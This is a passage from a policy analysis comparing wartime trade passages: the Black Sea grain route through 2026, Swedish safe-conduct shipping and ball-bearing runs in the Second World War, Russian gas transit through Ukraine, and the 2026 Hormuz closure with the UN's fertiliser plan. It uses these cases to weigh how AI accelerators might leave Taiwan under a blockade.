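On 19 July Russia announced that it would treat ships sailing to Ukrainian ports as possible carriers of military cargo. On 10 August Ukraine announced its own route, which follows the western shore and runs for much of its length through the territorial waters of Romania and Bulgaria, both members of NATO. The *Joseph Schulte*, a container ship stuck in Odesa since the invasion, left on 16 August. The first ships coming to load grain arrived a month later.

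Ukraine attacked the Russian fleet at the same time. A naval drone damaged a landing ship near Novorossiysk in August. In September Ukrainian missiles hit a submarine and another landing ship in dry dock at Sevastopol, and later that month they hit the fleet's headquarters. Russia moved many of its ships east to Novorossiysk, from where they could not easily stop merchant ships near Odesa. Russian missiles and drones could still reach the ports.

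| Period | What protected the ships | Farm exports a month from the Odesa ports |
|---|---|---|
| March to July 2022 | Nothing | Almost none |
| August 2022 to July 2023 | The grain agreement | 2.9 million tonnes on average, 4.2 million at best |
| December 2023 | Ukraine's own route | About 4.8 million tonnes |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | Ukraine's own route | About 2.9 million tonnes of grain |
| September 2026 | Nothing reliable | Under 0.5 million tonnes, including exports from Russia's nearby ports |

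The figure for 2025/26 is an estimate. Ukraine exported 38 million tonnes of grain that season, according to *Black Sea Port Blockages Threaten Ukraine's Next Grain Crop* (Good, 2026), and more than 90 per cent of its farm exports normally go through the Odesa ports. Ukraine's own route probably carried more than the estimate, which leaves out sunflower oil and other products that the agreement's total includes. The route also had no list of permitted cargo, so ships could take out steel and iron ore and bring in imports, none of which the grain agreement allowed.

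### The talks of 2025

In March 2025 the United States held separate talks with Russia and Ukraine in Riyadh. The White House announced that both had agreed to ensure safe navigation in the Black Sea, stop using force there and prevent the military use of merchant ships. It also said the United States would help Russia export food and fertiliser.

The Kremlin said the truce would begin only when Rosselkhozbank was back in SWIFT and several other restrictions were lifted. The European Union refused to relax its sanctions, and the truce never started. Once again, the government making the promise to Russia could not deliver the main part of it. Ukraine also needed a truce less than it had in 2022, because its own route was working.

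### The attacks of 2026

Ships kept using the route until the summer of 2026. In July alone, Ukraine recorded 57 attacks on vessels, 35 in port and 22 at sea, and 67 strikes on port facilities. MarineLink's *Black Sea Attacks Strain Global Commodity Flows* (2026) reports 14 attacks on vessels in all of 2025.

Ukraine was attacking Russian shipping as well. On 10 July Russia closed the canal between the River Don and the Sea of Azov after Ukraine attacked 13 vessels, ten of them tankers. Up to a quarter of Russia's grain exports pass through that sea, according to Al Majalla's *Could the Black Sea become the "Hormuz of food"?*. On 20 July three Russian missiles hit a ship carrying maize off Odesa and killed ten people. Both governments say they attack only targets linked to the war.

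Many shipowners stopped sending ships to Odesa in late July. In the first part of August Ukraine's grain exports were 76 per cent lower than a year earlier, and Ukraine offered Russia a truce at sea through a third party, according to MarineLink's *Ukraine Offers Russia Truce in Black Sea* (2026). Staying close to NATO territory no longer kept ships safe. *Black Sea grain war escalates* (Axe, 2026) shows the bulk carrier *Royad Mammadov* partly sunk after Russian drones hit it on 5 October, 20 nautical miles off Romania, outside the country's territorial waters.

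Ukraine has moved much of the trade to the Danube and the railways. In September the Danube ports handled about 1 million tonnes of farm goods and the railways 872,000 tonnes, together 86 per cent of the country's farm exports, according to UN figures cited in *UN Sees Global Wheat Trade Falling as Black Sea Shipments Slump* (Good, 2026). In early October up to 125 ships were waiting to enter the Danube's Sulina Canal, and delays reached two weeks. From 1 July to 4 December Ukraine exported 8.46 million tonnes of grain, pulses and flour, 34 per cent less than a year earlier. *Експорт українського зерна за 5 місяців скоротився на 34,29%* (h.ua, 2026) reports that the Danube and the railways can replace only about half of the lost port capacity.

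Russia's losses are also large. Its Azov and Black Sea ports shipped 596,000 tonnes of grain in November, less than a tenth of the amount a year earlier, according to BlackSeaNews. Russia sent more than 1.6 million tonnes through the Baltic instead.

In September, Türkiye and the UN tried to revive the 2022 approach, with HD again supplying mediators. gCaptain's *Turkey and UN Broker New Talks on Russia-Ukraine Black Sea Truce* (2026) reports that Russia wanted significant military concessions from Ukraine and sanctions relief. Lavrov called a return to the 2022 agreement "completely unacceptable and unrealistic".

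On 2 October Peskov rejected "piecemeal arrangements" and said Russia would keep trying to stop weapons and fuel from reaching Ukraine by sea, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Russia rejects limited Black Sea truce*. The Istanbul inspections had addressed the concern about weapons in 2022. Ukraine's condition was that any truce at sea must also cover energy infrastructure.

Türkiye, Egypt and India then suggested a smaller exchange. One of their ships would sail to a Ukrainian port while another sailed to a Russian port, and neither Russia nor Ukraine would attack them. Zelenskyy said that Russia opposed this too, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine ‘in talks’ with Türkiye, others to restore Black Sea trade*.

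In late October Russia let grain ships leave the Sea of Azov for the first time since July (Good, 2026, *Black Sea Shipping Attacks Hammer Russian and Ukrainian Grain Exports*). It did not stop its own attacks. In late November Ukraine said that Russia had hit two foreign ships carrying more than 100,000 tonnes of grain near Odesa (Good, 2026, *Ukraine Says Russia Hit Two Grain Ships Near Odesa*). There was still no truce in early December.

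### Did agreement or force open the route?

Until the summer of 2026, it was easier to argue for force than for an agreement. Ukraine kept its own route open without Russia's consent for almost three years, while the agreement lasted less than one, and Ukraine's route carried at least as much food. On this view, the agreement mainly gave Russia a way to delay ships that Ukraine could have protected by itself.

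Ukraine probably could not have opened its own shipping route in July 2022. It had fewer naval drones and had not yet received the long-range missiles that later hit the docks at Sevastopol. The agreement also gave shipowners and insurers a year's experience of sailing to Odesa in wartime, which may have made them more willing to try that route.

The events of 2026 further weaken the case for force. Ukraine had driven the Russian fleet away from Odesa, but a port within range of missiles and drones stays open only while the other side limits its attacks. Russia increased its attacks, and the ports closed. Ukraine did similar damage to Russia's exports but still could not reopen its own ports.

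Mutual restraint may explain the quieter years. From August 2023 Russia and Ukraine could each damage the other's exports, but for most of the next three years neither waged an all-out campaign against merchant ships. The evidence for restraint is circumstantial, since Russia often bombed Ukraine's ports in those years and may have lacked the drones to do more. But the end of mutual restraint would explain why both countries' trade collapsed in the same month.

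The route opened in 2022 because Russia consented. Ukrainian force kept it open later, probably helped by Russia's fear of retaliation. A state planning to move AI hardware through a war should not expect any of these conditions to last for years.

### Guarantees shorter than a production run

Making an advanced processor from a blank wafer takes roughly three to four months. Joining it to its memory, testing it and mounting it on a tray takes several more weeks, so a reasonable estimate for the whole process is five months. A wafer started on the first day of a 120-day guarantee would become a finished accelerator about a month after the guarantee expired. A one-year guarantee would cover wafers started in its first seven months.

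Grain exporters had an easier start because the grain was already in the silos when Ukraine and Russia signed. But farmers who sow wheat in autumn don't harvest it until the following summer, so they need to believe that they will be able to sell it. Good reports that in November 2026 Ukraine's agriculture minister, Taras Vysotskyi, warned that the grain harvest could fall from 62 million tonnes in 2026 to 30 million in 2027 if the blocked ports led farmers to plant less. He expected the maize harvest to fall most. The wheat was already sown, but that crop could still shrink by up to a third if farmers spent less on it.

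TSMC would probably react less sharply than a farmer to the approaching end of a term. A chip factory costs a great deal even when idle, and finished chips can be stored, so the company would have good reason to keep starting wafers. The risk would be large, though, because at the estimated rate of 17,000 accelerators a day, about 2.5 million would be at some stage of production when a guarantee lapsed. Foreign suppliers might hesitate sooner, since a South Korean memory maker would not want to send its best chips to Taiwan if they might not get out again.

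### Notice, penalties and stocks

A longer notice period would help more than a longer fixed term. Under a 120-day term, the remaining protection shrinks every day until the parties renew the agreement. If a party had to give six months' notice before leaving, buyers would always have at least six months of protection left until a party gave notice. The agreement should also cover every accelerator whose wafer TSMC started before the notice. The factory's production records could show which accelerators qualified, although China would want a neutral office to check the records.

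A notice period works only if there is a substantial penalty for leaving early. Russia suspended its part in the grain agreement within a day, without penalty. Negotiators could ask each side to deposit money with a neutral bank and forfeit it for stopping traffic without notice. But if China thought that withholding accelerators would give it an advantage in AI, it might accept losing even several billion dollars. It would also hesitate to leave that much money abroad during a war.

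Linked deliveries would be easier to enforce. Under the exchange that Türkiye, Egypt and India proposed, a country that attacked the other's ship would immediately put its own trade at risk, and no court would have to rule. An exchange of accelerators for other chips would work the same way if both sides made small deliveries every few days. Russia's refusal shows that the method works only if both sides want the deliveries more than they want to hurt each other.

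Stockpiles of accelerators would help cover a gap between guarantees. After July 2023, about two months passed before new grain ships reached the Odesa ports. A stockpile equal to two months of Nvidia's estimated sales would be about 14,300 racks, worth around $72 billion. It would lose between $1.4 billion and $2.3 billion in value every month, by Data Gravity's estimate of depreciation. Companies could reduce the cost by storing only the processors and memory, but few would leave scarce chips unused for long. Even a two-month stockpile would have run out during the Black Sea closure of 2026, which has already lasted more than four months.

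Sales contracts could determine who bears the loss from a suspension. If buyers paid when an accelerator left the production line instead of on delivery, TSMC and its suppliers could afford to keep working through a short suspension. Buyers would then own hardware they could not collect, so they would want a government guarantee or a lower price.

Even with these measures, a short guarantee would not be a sound basis for building a factory. TSMC began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. A four-year project would need twelve consecutive 120-day terms, which means eleven renewals. If each renewal had a 90 per cent chance of success, the chance of getting all eleven would be 31 per cent. The grain agreement was renewed in three of four attempts, and at that rate the chance would be about 4 per cent. A company deciding where to build would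 do better to ignore the renewal dates and consider how the war was likely to end.

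## Other wartime passages for industrial goods, gas and fertiliser

Diplomats could argue for the Black Sea agreement more easily because grain feeds people, and there is no similar humanitarian argument for AI accelerators. But warring states have sometimes let ordinary industrial goods and fuel pass, so a cargo may not need a humanitarian purpose. Such a purpose may also not be enough to secure passage, since Iran and the United States failed to agree on passage for fertiliser in 2026 even though the UN warned that millions could go hungry.

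### Swedish trade through two blockades

Sweden was neutral in the Second World War, but from April 1940 its ships could reach the Atlantic only if both Germany and Britain let them through. Germany invaded Denmark and Norway that month and mined the Skagerrak, the strait between Sweden's west coast and the North Sea. Britain was already blockading German-held Europe.

Swedish diplomats spent the rest of 1940 persuading Germany and Britain to allow a limited trade, and early in 1941 the first ships left Gothenburg under safe conduct. Both governments had to approve every voyage. The ships kept to agreed routes and lit their Swedish markings at night so that submarines and aircraft could recognise them. Usually only about five ships a month sailed in each direction. They brought in oil, animal feed, cotton and hides, largely from the Americas, and took out paper, wood pulp and machinery. Some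 of the imports helped to feed Swedes, but most of the trade was ordinary commerce.

Germany had reason to agree because it bought iron ore and ball bearings from Sweden, whose industry would have been a poorer supplier without oil and raw materials. Germany also gained leverage over Sweden, because it could stop the ships at any time. Britain wanted to keep Sweden from depending entirely on Germany, and it was chartering many of the Swedish merchant ships that German mines had kept from returning home. It could also use its navicerts to keep Sweden from importing a surplus to resell to Germany.

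In January 1943, Germany suspended the Gothenburg safe-conduct traffic because Sweden had allowed two Norwegian ships under British control, the *Dicto* and the *Lionel*, to prepare to run the German blockade. Stopping the traffic was an easy way to punish Sweden, although the two ships were not part of it. The traffic resumed in the spring. Mines and mistaken attacks sank several ships that had safe conduct.

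Even with these interruptions, the traffic ran for about four years, much longer than the grain agreement, probably because the goods went to a neutral country. Neither Germany nor Britain had to let cargo through to its enemy, and each could limit what the other gained indirectly.

### Ball bearings for both sides

The Gothenburg company SKF was one of the world's largest makers of ball bearings, which let the moving parts of engines, guns and machine tools turn smoothly. Like AI accelerators, its bearings were small, valuable for their weight and hard to replace quickly. SKF sold them to both Germany and Britain.

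Germany could ship its bearings across the Baltic. British orders had to cross waters that Germany controlled, and Germany would not give them safe conduct. Britain therefore fetched them without permission:

- In January 1941 five Norwegian merchant ships slipped out of Sweden and reached Britain with about 25,000 tons of steel, bearings and machinery.
- In the spring of 1942 ten more ships tried. Two got through, two turned back and six were lost. The *Dicto* and the *Lionel* were the two that turned back.
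- From October 1943 to March 1944 a few fast motor boats, originally built as gunboats, brought back roughly 350 tonnes. The Germans captured one of them.
- British civil aircraft flew smaller loads from Stockholm to Scotland, usually at night. The fastest, converted Mosquito bombers, could carry only about half a tonne each.

Germany allowed Sweden's general trade but tried to stop shipments of bearings to Britain, though both left the same coast in the same years. Its choice depended on who would receive the goods and had little to do with humanitarian need, since the trade it allowed included industrial goods such as wood pulp. In a war between China and the United States, accelerators bound for the United States would be in the same position as the bearings, while those bound for a neutral country would be closer to Sweden's general trade.

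The motor boats also show how much a blockade-runner can achieve with a small, valuable cargo. The trays of a GB300 rack weigh about 0.68 tonnes, so the 350 tonnes the boats carried in five months would equal the trays of more than 500 racks, worth about $2.4 billion. But Nvidia's estimated sales reach that value in about two days. Modern radar and satellites would also make such trips harder to hide. Smuggling might supply a few urgent customers, but it couldn't replace an air route.

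American bombers attacked Germany's own bearing factories at Schweinfurt in 1943, and the following year American and British negotiators pressed SKF to cut its sales to Germany. SKF agreed in return for compensation and Allied orders. In a war over Taiwan, neutral sellers of production inputs, such as a Japanese wafer maker, could face similar pressure from both sides, even if every ship had permission to sail.

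### Russian gas through Ukraine

For almost three years after the invasion, Russia kept sending gas through Ukrainian pipelines to customers in Europe, and Ukraine let it through. The gas heated homes, but the trade was commercial and earned Russia far more than it earned Ukraine.

The trade rested on a contract from December 2019. Russia's Gazprom had agreed to send 65 billion cubic metres in 2020 and 40 billion in each of the next four years, and to pay for that capacity even if it didn't use it. Actual volumes fell well short once the war began:

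| Year | Gas through Ukraine (billion cubic metres) | Share of the 40 billion in the contract |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About 42 | 104% |
| 2022 | About 20 | 51% |
| 2023 | About 15 | 37% |
| 2024 | About 15 | 39% |

Part of the fall came from a dispute over one of the two places where gas entered Ukraine. In May 2022 Ukraine stopped accepting gas at Sokhranivka because Russian forces had taken over a compressor station on that line. It offered to take the gas at the other entry point, Sudzha, but Gazprom refused to move it. Gazprom then paid only for the gas it sent, and Ukraine's state energy company, Naftogaz, took Gazprom to arbitration. In June 2025 a tribunal in Switzerland awarded Naftogaz about $1.4 billion, although the money may be hard to collect.

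In the last years of the contract, Ukraine received roughly $800 million a year in fees before its own costs, and Russia sold the gas for around $5 billion. Ukraine had other reasons to keep the trade going. It needed the support of several European countries that still relied on Russian gas, including Austria and Slovakia. It may also have hoped that Russia would spare pipelines that carried Russian exports. Russia largely spared them, although it bombed many other parts of Ukraine's energy system.

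Inspection was simple because meters at the border recorded how much gas passed and a gas pipeline cannot carry hidden weapons. No state guaranteed the arrangement, so it depended on a commercial contract, an arbitration clause and customers in the EU. The gas kept flowing even after August 2024, when Ukrainian troops captured Sudzha, the Russian town where the last working meters stood.

Ukraine ended the trade by refusing to renew the contract, which expired on 1 January 2025. By then the route supplied only about 5 per cent of the EU's gas imports, and most buyers had arranged other supplies. Zelenskyy said he would not let Russia earn billions more while it was killing Ukrainians. He had offered to consider continued transit if Russia received no payment until after the war, but Russia had little reason to accept. Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, objected and threatened to cut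 off electricity to Ukraine, but could not change the decision. The worst shortage was in Transnistria, a breakaway region of Moldova with a Russian garrison, where homes lost heating in midwinter.

The gas trade had an advantage over the grain agreement because the two governments did not have to negotiate it during the war, only avoid cancelling it. A long-term contract for Taiwanese chips, signed in peacetime with an arbitration clause and both Chinese and American buyers, might similarly give both sides a reason to leave some trade alone. But pipeline gas cannot easily be redirected to other customers, while China could let through chips bound for its own buyers and stop the rest. The gas trade also ended when Ukraine's partners no longer needed it, and China will likewise have less reason to leave the chip trade alone if its companies stop needing Taiwanese chips.

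### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

Before the war over Iran, the Strait of Hormuz carried about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas, roughly a third of traded urea (the most widely used fertiliser) and nearly half of seaborne sulphur. American and Israeli forces began striking Iran on 28 February 2026, and the strait had closed by 2 March, according to Chatham House's *How to keep the Strait of Hormuz open in the long term* (2026). Iran laid mines, attacked ships and charged those it let through.

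The United States added a second blockade on 13 April, six days after it and Iran announced a ceasefire, and began stopping ships bound for or leaving Iranian ports. In June the two countries signed a 14-point interim accord meant to reopen the strait and allow 60 days of talks. MarineLink's *US, Iran Discuss Peace Deal, Restarting Shipping* (2026) reports that they were soon exchanging strikes again over what the accord meant. Iran announced on 11 July that it had closed the strait, and the United States resumed its blockade three days later.

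The number of ships crossing followed these events closely:

| Time in 2026 | Ships a day | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| Before 28 February | 125 to 130 | Open to all |
| First half of June | 10 or 11 | Before the interim accord took effect |
| Around 24 June | More than 25 | Interim accord in force |
| 15 July | 9 | Strait closed again and US blockade resumed |
| Late July | About 5 | Fighting continued |

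The figures, which come from ship-tracking companies and the UN, miss some ships because captains often switched off their transponders to avoid attack. The undercount probably grew later in the year, when the United States began moving tankers through more discreetly.

### Passage for "non-hostile" ships

Iran let some ships through while keeping most out. On 22 March it told the IMO in a letter that "non-hostile" ships could pass. *The Easy Win That Could Help Unlock the Strait of Hormuz* (Vigersky, 2026) reports that Iran's ambassador in Geneva promised a few days later to "facilitate and expedite" humanitarian and agricultural shipments.

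Iran decided which ships could pass by their nationality and loyalty, rather than by their cargo as the grain agreement did. Ships had to enter Iranian waters, where the Revolutionary Guards, the branch of Iran's forces that runs the strait, checked them and collected a fee. This was cheaper for Iran than searching holds, and it required no treaty, UN office or concession to the United States. It also let Iran reward friendly governments and frighten others.

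The rule became harsher over time. In August a new Iranian body, the Persian Gulf Strait Authority, blacklisted 45 tankers for crossing without following its rules. MarineLink's *Iran Blacklists 45 Tankers for Crossing Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that some belonged to the state shipping companies of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Iran threatened to fine or detain the listed ships, to seize their cargoes, and to list any other ship that exchanged cargo with them.

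The offer was less useful to shipowners than it sounded. A merchant ship may fly the flag of one country, belong to a company in a second, carry cargo from a third and have an insurer in a fourth, so its owner cannot be sure which of these Iran will judge it by. The United States also lists the Revolutionary Guards as a terrorist organisation, so an owner who paid them risked American sanctions. Most of the nine ships that crossed on 15 July used the Iranian route, according to MarineLink's *Hormuz Crossings Decline as US Renews Iran Blockade* (2026), but traffic that day was only about 7 per cent of normal.

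A state blockading Taiwan might want to use the same method. Its inspectors could learn little from looking at a rack of accelerators, but they could easily read the airline's name and the buyer's address. The state could let some customers' chips through and refuse others without publishing a cargo list. Governments hoping to buy accelerators would then compete for its favour, which would make a joint agreement harder to reach.

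### The UN evacuation

The UN did arrange one passage through the Strait of Hormuz. In June, about 500 to 600 ships were stuck inside the Gulf with some 11,000 seafarers on board. Once the interim accord was in place, the IMO announced a plan to get them out. MarineLink's *Ships Begin Sailing Through Hormuz According to UN Evacuation Plan* (2026) describes how the plan worked.

Mines had made the usual shipping lanes down the middle of the strait unsafe, so the IMO set up two temporary tracks, a northern one through Iranian waters and a southern one through waters that Oman and the United States coordinated. Captains had to wait for instructions before sailing, to keep ships from crowding together. The plan covered only outbound ships, whatever their cargo, and owners remained responsible for judging the danger.

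With two tracks, a ship could leave through either side's waters, so nobody had to settle who controlled the strait. The plan also needed no cargo inspection, because both governments already wanted the stranded ships gone.

On 25 June, two days after announcing the plan, the IMO paused it because of an attack on a container ship operated by Taiwan's Evergreen. By then about 115 ships and 2,500 seafarers had left, according to *UN agency working to restart Hormuz evacuations after ship attack* (Saul, 2026). This was only about a fifth of the ships, but it was a good result for two days' work. The grain agreement survived the missile strike on Odesa the day after its signing partly because no grain ship had yet sailed. The IMO already had crews at sea and no power to protect them, so it could hardly have continued.

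### The UN plan for fertiliser

Guterres had begun work on a narrower and longer-lasting arrangement in March, when he set up a task force for the strait. Its leader, Jorge Moreira da Silva, runs the UN Office for Project Services (UNOPS), which manages projects for other UN bodies and governments. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business organisation, also takes part, as do the IMO and the UN's trade and development body.

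Moreira da Silva, in *It is time for a confidence-building Operational Mechanism*, names three models. The first is the grain agreement, and the other two are UN systems for checking cargo bound for Yemen and for Gaza. His plan is limited to fertilisers and the raw materials for making them. Its main parts resemble the grain agreement's, down to the name of its office:

- A Joint Coordination Centre in Salalah, in southern Oman, would register ships and meet daily to give each one a route and a time.
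- Local officials and UN monitors would check the cargo as workers loaded it at Gulf ports.
- The centre would track each ship through the strait and publish weekly reports.
- The arrangement would be temporary, although the plan sets no fixed term.

The biggest change is that ships would not have to stop for inspection. In *As confusion reigns over Hormuz talks, Fortune gets exclusive access*, Hancock (2026) explains that a member state could request a second check on a ship that met certain criteria. Salalah's port authority would carry it out while UN monitors watched, and the centre's members would see the result before the ship went on. The inspectors would work for neither Iran nor the United States, so neither country could slow the whole corridor as Russia could in Istanbul by limiting its own inspectors' work. Either could still cause delays by requesting many second checks if the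 criteria were not strict enough.

Salalah is safe for the office but awkward for inspections because it lies on the Arabian Sea, more than 1,000 kilometres from the strait. A loaded ship leaving the Gulf would pass through Hormuz before reaching Salalah, so the check at the loading port would have to satisfy Iran. Salalah would be more useful for inspecting inbound ships, which could be carrying weapons to the Gulf states.

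The UN asked for only limited traffic through the Strait of Hormuz. Moreira da Silva told Reuters that five ships a day would be enough to supply the countries most in need, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, Iran must agree to Hormuz fertilizer plan*. That is about 4 per cent of normal traffic. If all five were loaded and each carried 33,000 tonnes, the grain corridor's average load, they would move about 5 million tonnes a month, more than the corridor did in its best month. If the five included empty ships going in, the total would be about half that.

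Guterres made the offer publicly on 24 August. He promised that the UN "would not authorize passage" or change any state's rights, according to AFP's *UN offers to facilitate fertilizer transit through Hormuz*, and said every country in the conflict would have to accept the plan. In mid-October Moreira da Silva said the UN could start within seven to ten days of an agreement, and warned that farmers would miss the planting season unless one was reached within weeks. He repeated the request for five ships on 14 November, at climate talks in Antalya. Neither Iran nor the United States had approved the plan by then, eight months after Guterres set up the task force, according to AFP's *UN urges US, Iran to allow fertiliser shipments through Strait of Hormuz*. The grain agreement had taken less than five months from HD's first concept note to the signing.

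### The case for the plan

John Denton, who heads the ICC, argues that the grain agreement succeeded because both sides gained from it, Ukraine by exporting wheat and sunflower products and Russia by exporting fertiliser. He says the Hormuz conflict offers only escalation, and that a neutral office could change that. He adds that a government cannot reopen a trade route just by declaring it open, because shipowners, insurers and banks all have to believe it is.

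Events after the April ceasefire support his second point well, since Iran announced that ships could pass and very few did. His first point is weaker. The UN promised to help Russia export fertiliser, but Russian ammonia never flowed through Ukraine again, and Russia complained about this when it left the grain agreement. More importantly, the Hormuz plan doesn't include the kind of exchange Denton describes. It would help farmers in Africa and Asia and fertiliser producers around the Gulf, but it offers little to the two governments that have to approve it.

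The humanitarian argument is stronger. Fertiliser prices had risen by about 30 per cent by November, and Moreira da Silva named Sudan, Somalia, Nepal and Bangladesh among the countries in difficulty. He warned that 45 million people could face acute food insecurity, a World Food Programme estimate he had already used in July. In the ICC's own study, cereal prices rise by up to 81 per cent if the disruption continues, but this is an upper limit from an organisation campaigning for the plan and is better read as a warning than a forecast.

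There is also evidence that fertiliser needs special treatment. IFPRI found that it made up a "very negligible" share of the shipping that resumed between mid-June and mid-July, apparently because owners with a limited number of safe voyages used them for other cargoes. AI hardware could face a similar problem. Buyers would pay very high prices to get accelerators out of Taiwan, but cheaper production inputs, such as cleaning chemicals, might need reserved space on the ships going in.

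In April, Sam Vigersky, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations and a former American humanitarian negotiator at the UN, called for the UN to start with an even smaller corridor, for relief supplies alone. Aid agencies had medicines stuck in Dubai and 70,000 tonnes of food stranded at sea, enough to feed four million people for a month. He argued that Iran and the United States could easily agree to let these through, and that a first success would build trust for talks on fertiliser and fuel. He also criticised Guterres for leaving the UN's humanitarian office out of the task force's leadership.

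The American blockade gives Vigersky's argument some support, since US forces let aid ships through. But his main precedent, the grain agreement, does not fit, because he describes it as a humanitarian corridor and most of its cargo was commercial. The agreement shows that enemies may allow trade that benefits both, but it offers little evidence about whether a small relief corridor leads to a larger commercial one.

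### The case against it

Chatham House, a research institute in London, argued in April that neither the grain agreement nor the Montreux Convention could serve as a model, because no Gulf country has the "geography, politics, or capabilities" to guarantee passage as Türkiye did. Oman comes closest, because it owns the southern side of the Strait of Hormuz and has good relations with both Iran and the United States. But ships don't have to pass through an Omani harbour, and Oman cannot keep either country's navy out the way Türkiye could in the Black Sea.

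In early August, Iran and Oman agreed in principle on a route that would last two to four months, according to The Straits Times' *Iran says deal with Oman on Hormuz agreed in principle* (2026). Three days later, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araqchi, said Iran would not open the route until the United States paid compensation and ended its sanctions and military threats, according to MarineLink's *Iran Ties Hormuz Reopening to US Concessions* (2026). Denton had doubted that a deal without the United States could hold, and he seems to have been right.

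Chatham House prefers the Malacca Strait as a model. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and later Thailand coordinated their naval patrols there from 2004, and in 2006 London's insurers stopped listing the strait as a war risk. Malacca is a poor match for Hormuz because its patrols targeted pirates, whom all the coastal states wanted to stop, while the main threat to ships in Hormuz comes from a coastal state. The institute's more promising proposal is to run convoys that mix Iranian exports with other countries' ships, so that Iran would lose its own cargo if it attacked. Türkiye, Egypt and India proposed much the same exchange for the Black Sea that autumn.

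Philip Theiss raises a different objection in *The Limits of the Black Sea Analogy for the Gulf's Food Security*, which is that milk cannot wait weeks for an inspection the way grain could. By his figures, the Gulf countries import 70 to 90 per cent of their food through the strait, and much of it is dairy and fresh produce. He supports a fertiliser corridor as a first step but notes that the UN plan does not mention perishable imports.

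Theiss says that inspecting a grain ship could take up to two weeks, but the inspections themselves usually took a few hours, and the ships spent the rest of the time in a queue. Faster searches would therefore not help much if governments could still decide how many ships to search. His general point still holds, and it applies to inputs that don't keep, such as liquid helium.

### Why Iran and the United States did not agree

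The UN's promise not to change anyone's rights in the strait may have counted against its plan. The promise was meant to spare each side from having to accept the other's claims, but two senior Iranian sources told Reuters that Iran was determined to win recognition of its control over the strait and its right to charge fees. Iran also reads Article 5 of the June accord as giving it the power to manage shipping there, which the United States disputes. An office in Oman that charged no fees and recognised no Iranian authority would have denied Iran what it most wanted. In 2022 Russia had no comparable claim to the waters off Odesa.

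Iran also had a bargaining reason not to let fertiliser through separately. In September, negotiators in New York discussed reopening the strait in stages in return for an end to the American blockade. MarineLink's *US, Iran Explore Phased Deal to Reopen Hormuz, End Blockade* (2026) reports that neither side wanted to give up its leverage first. Fertiliser was part of Iran's leverage, because shortages in Africa and Asia put pressure on Washington as well as Tehran. Letting it through would have eased some of that pressure without getting Iran anything in return.

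The United States needed an agreement less and less. When Reuters asked about the fertiliser plan in October, a State Department spokesman replied that American forces had helped thousands of commercial ships through the strait. *Oil extends rally as attacks on Gulf shipping mount* (Pan, 2026) reports that by November Gulf oil exports were above 80 per cent of their pre-war level. Some of that oil travelled through pipelines that avoid the strait, and the rest moved by ship. *Investors Break Oil Gains Pattern As Glut Signs Persist* (Ship & Bunker, 2026) quotes a description of tankers crossing at night with their transponders and the crews' phones switched off, then transferring the oil to other ships waiting in the Gulf of Oman.

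Chatham House's April judgement that force could not open the strait now looks too pessimistic for oil, although using force is expensive and dangerous. Naharnet's *Oil is still flowing from the Mideast but the situation is fragile* (2026) counts 26 seafarers killed at work since the war began. On the first two days of December, Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that five tankers had struck mines. Fertiliser benefited much less from American protection, and IFPRI said in September that shipments out of the Gulf remained largely halted.

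The latest signs for a fertiliser agreement are discouraging. On 1 December Trump said that Washington no longer saw a need for an agreement with Tehran, according to EconoTimes' *Brent Settles at $94.79 as Hormuz Shipping Risks Lift Oil Prices* (2026). He meant a general settlement, and a fertiliser agreement could in theory be reached without one. But if he thinks he can manage without Iran's consent, he has little reason to offer Iran anything in return for it.

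### Helium and the fertiliser list

The UN plan covers only fertilisers and related raw materials, so it excludes helium. Its list does include some chemicals that matter to chipmakers. One is sulphur, which fertiliser producers turn into sulphuric acid. Chip factories use a very pure form of the acid to clean wafers. A ship carrying sulphur could therefore help a chip factory even though the list does not include electronics.

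Including helium would have added very little traffic. Qatar's normal output would fill about 2,100 of the specialised containers a year, or 40 a week, and one small container ship could carry a week's worth. But Qatar can produce helium only while it is also shipping natural gas, so negotiators would have had to let the gas tankers through too.

The IMO's evacuation was open to ships regardless of cargo, so a ship carrying helium containers could have joined it. Any helium on board since the start of March would have been there for almost four months, more than twice the time suppliers normally have to deliver it. Even empty, the containers would have been worth rescuing, because suppliers elsewhere could refill them. But the evacuation did not let ships into the Gulf, so it could not have restarted the trade.

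### How much the humanitarian label helped

The Swedish trade and the Russian gas show that enemies will let commercial goods through for years if stopping them would do themselves more harm than good. Fertiliser had a much stronger humanitarian case than either, but it did not get through because the governments in control saw more advantage in waiting. A humanitarian label probably does help a little. Aid ships passed the American blockade while others turned back, and African pressure seems to have influenced Russia in 2022. AI hardware would not have that label, so its supporters would need to offer the blockading state a larger material gain.

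| | Gothenburg traffic, 1941–45 | Russian gas through Ukraine, 2022–24 | UN fertiliser plan for Hormuz, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo | General Swedish imports and exports | Natural gas for European buyers | Fertiliser and its raw materials |
| Gains to each side | Germany kept a useful supplier; Britain kept Sweden from depending on Germany | Russia earned about $5 billion a year; Ukraine earned fees and kept its partners supplied | Little for Iran or the United States beyond goodwill |
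| Guarantor | None; neutral Sweden organised the voyages | None; a commercial contract and arbitration | Oman as host, with the UN as coordinator |
| Inspection | Both sides approved each voyage; British certificates limited imports | Meters at the border | At loading, with a second check on request |
| Outcome | About four years, with suspensions | Almost three years of war, until Ukraine let the contract expire | Not approved by mid-November 2026 |

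## Applying the model to a blockade of Taiwan

China could restrict Taiwan's trade by demanding paperwork, by closing the ports or by going to war with the United States. Its choice would largely determine whether negotiators could get accelerators out of Taiwan and production inputs in.

### Three situations

CSIS, a research institute in Washington, has studied how China might quarantine, blockade or invade Taiwan. Its *How China Could Quarantine Taiwan*, which draws on tabletop exercises, expert surveys and private consultations, considers a quarantine led by China's coast guard the most likely of the three in the near term. It describes two scenarios, one covering a single port and the other the whole island. In both, China announces "enhanced customs inspection rules", and cargo ships and tankers must send declarations to Chinese authorities before they enter Taiwan. In the single-port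 scenario, nearly 30 warships keep foreign navies and coast guards away, according to Taiwan News. If most companies comply, China begins to scale back after about a week.

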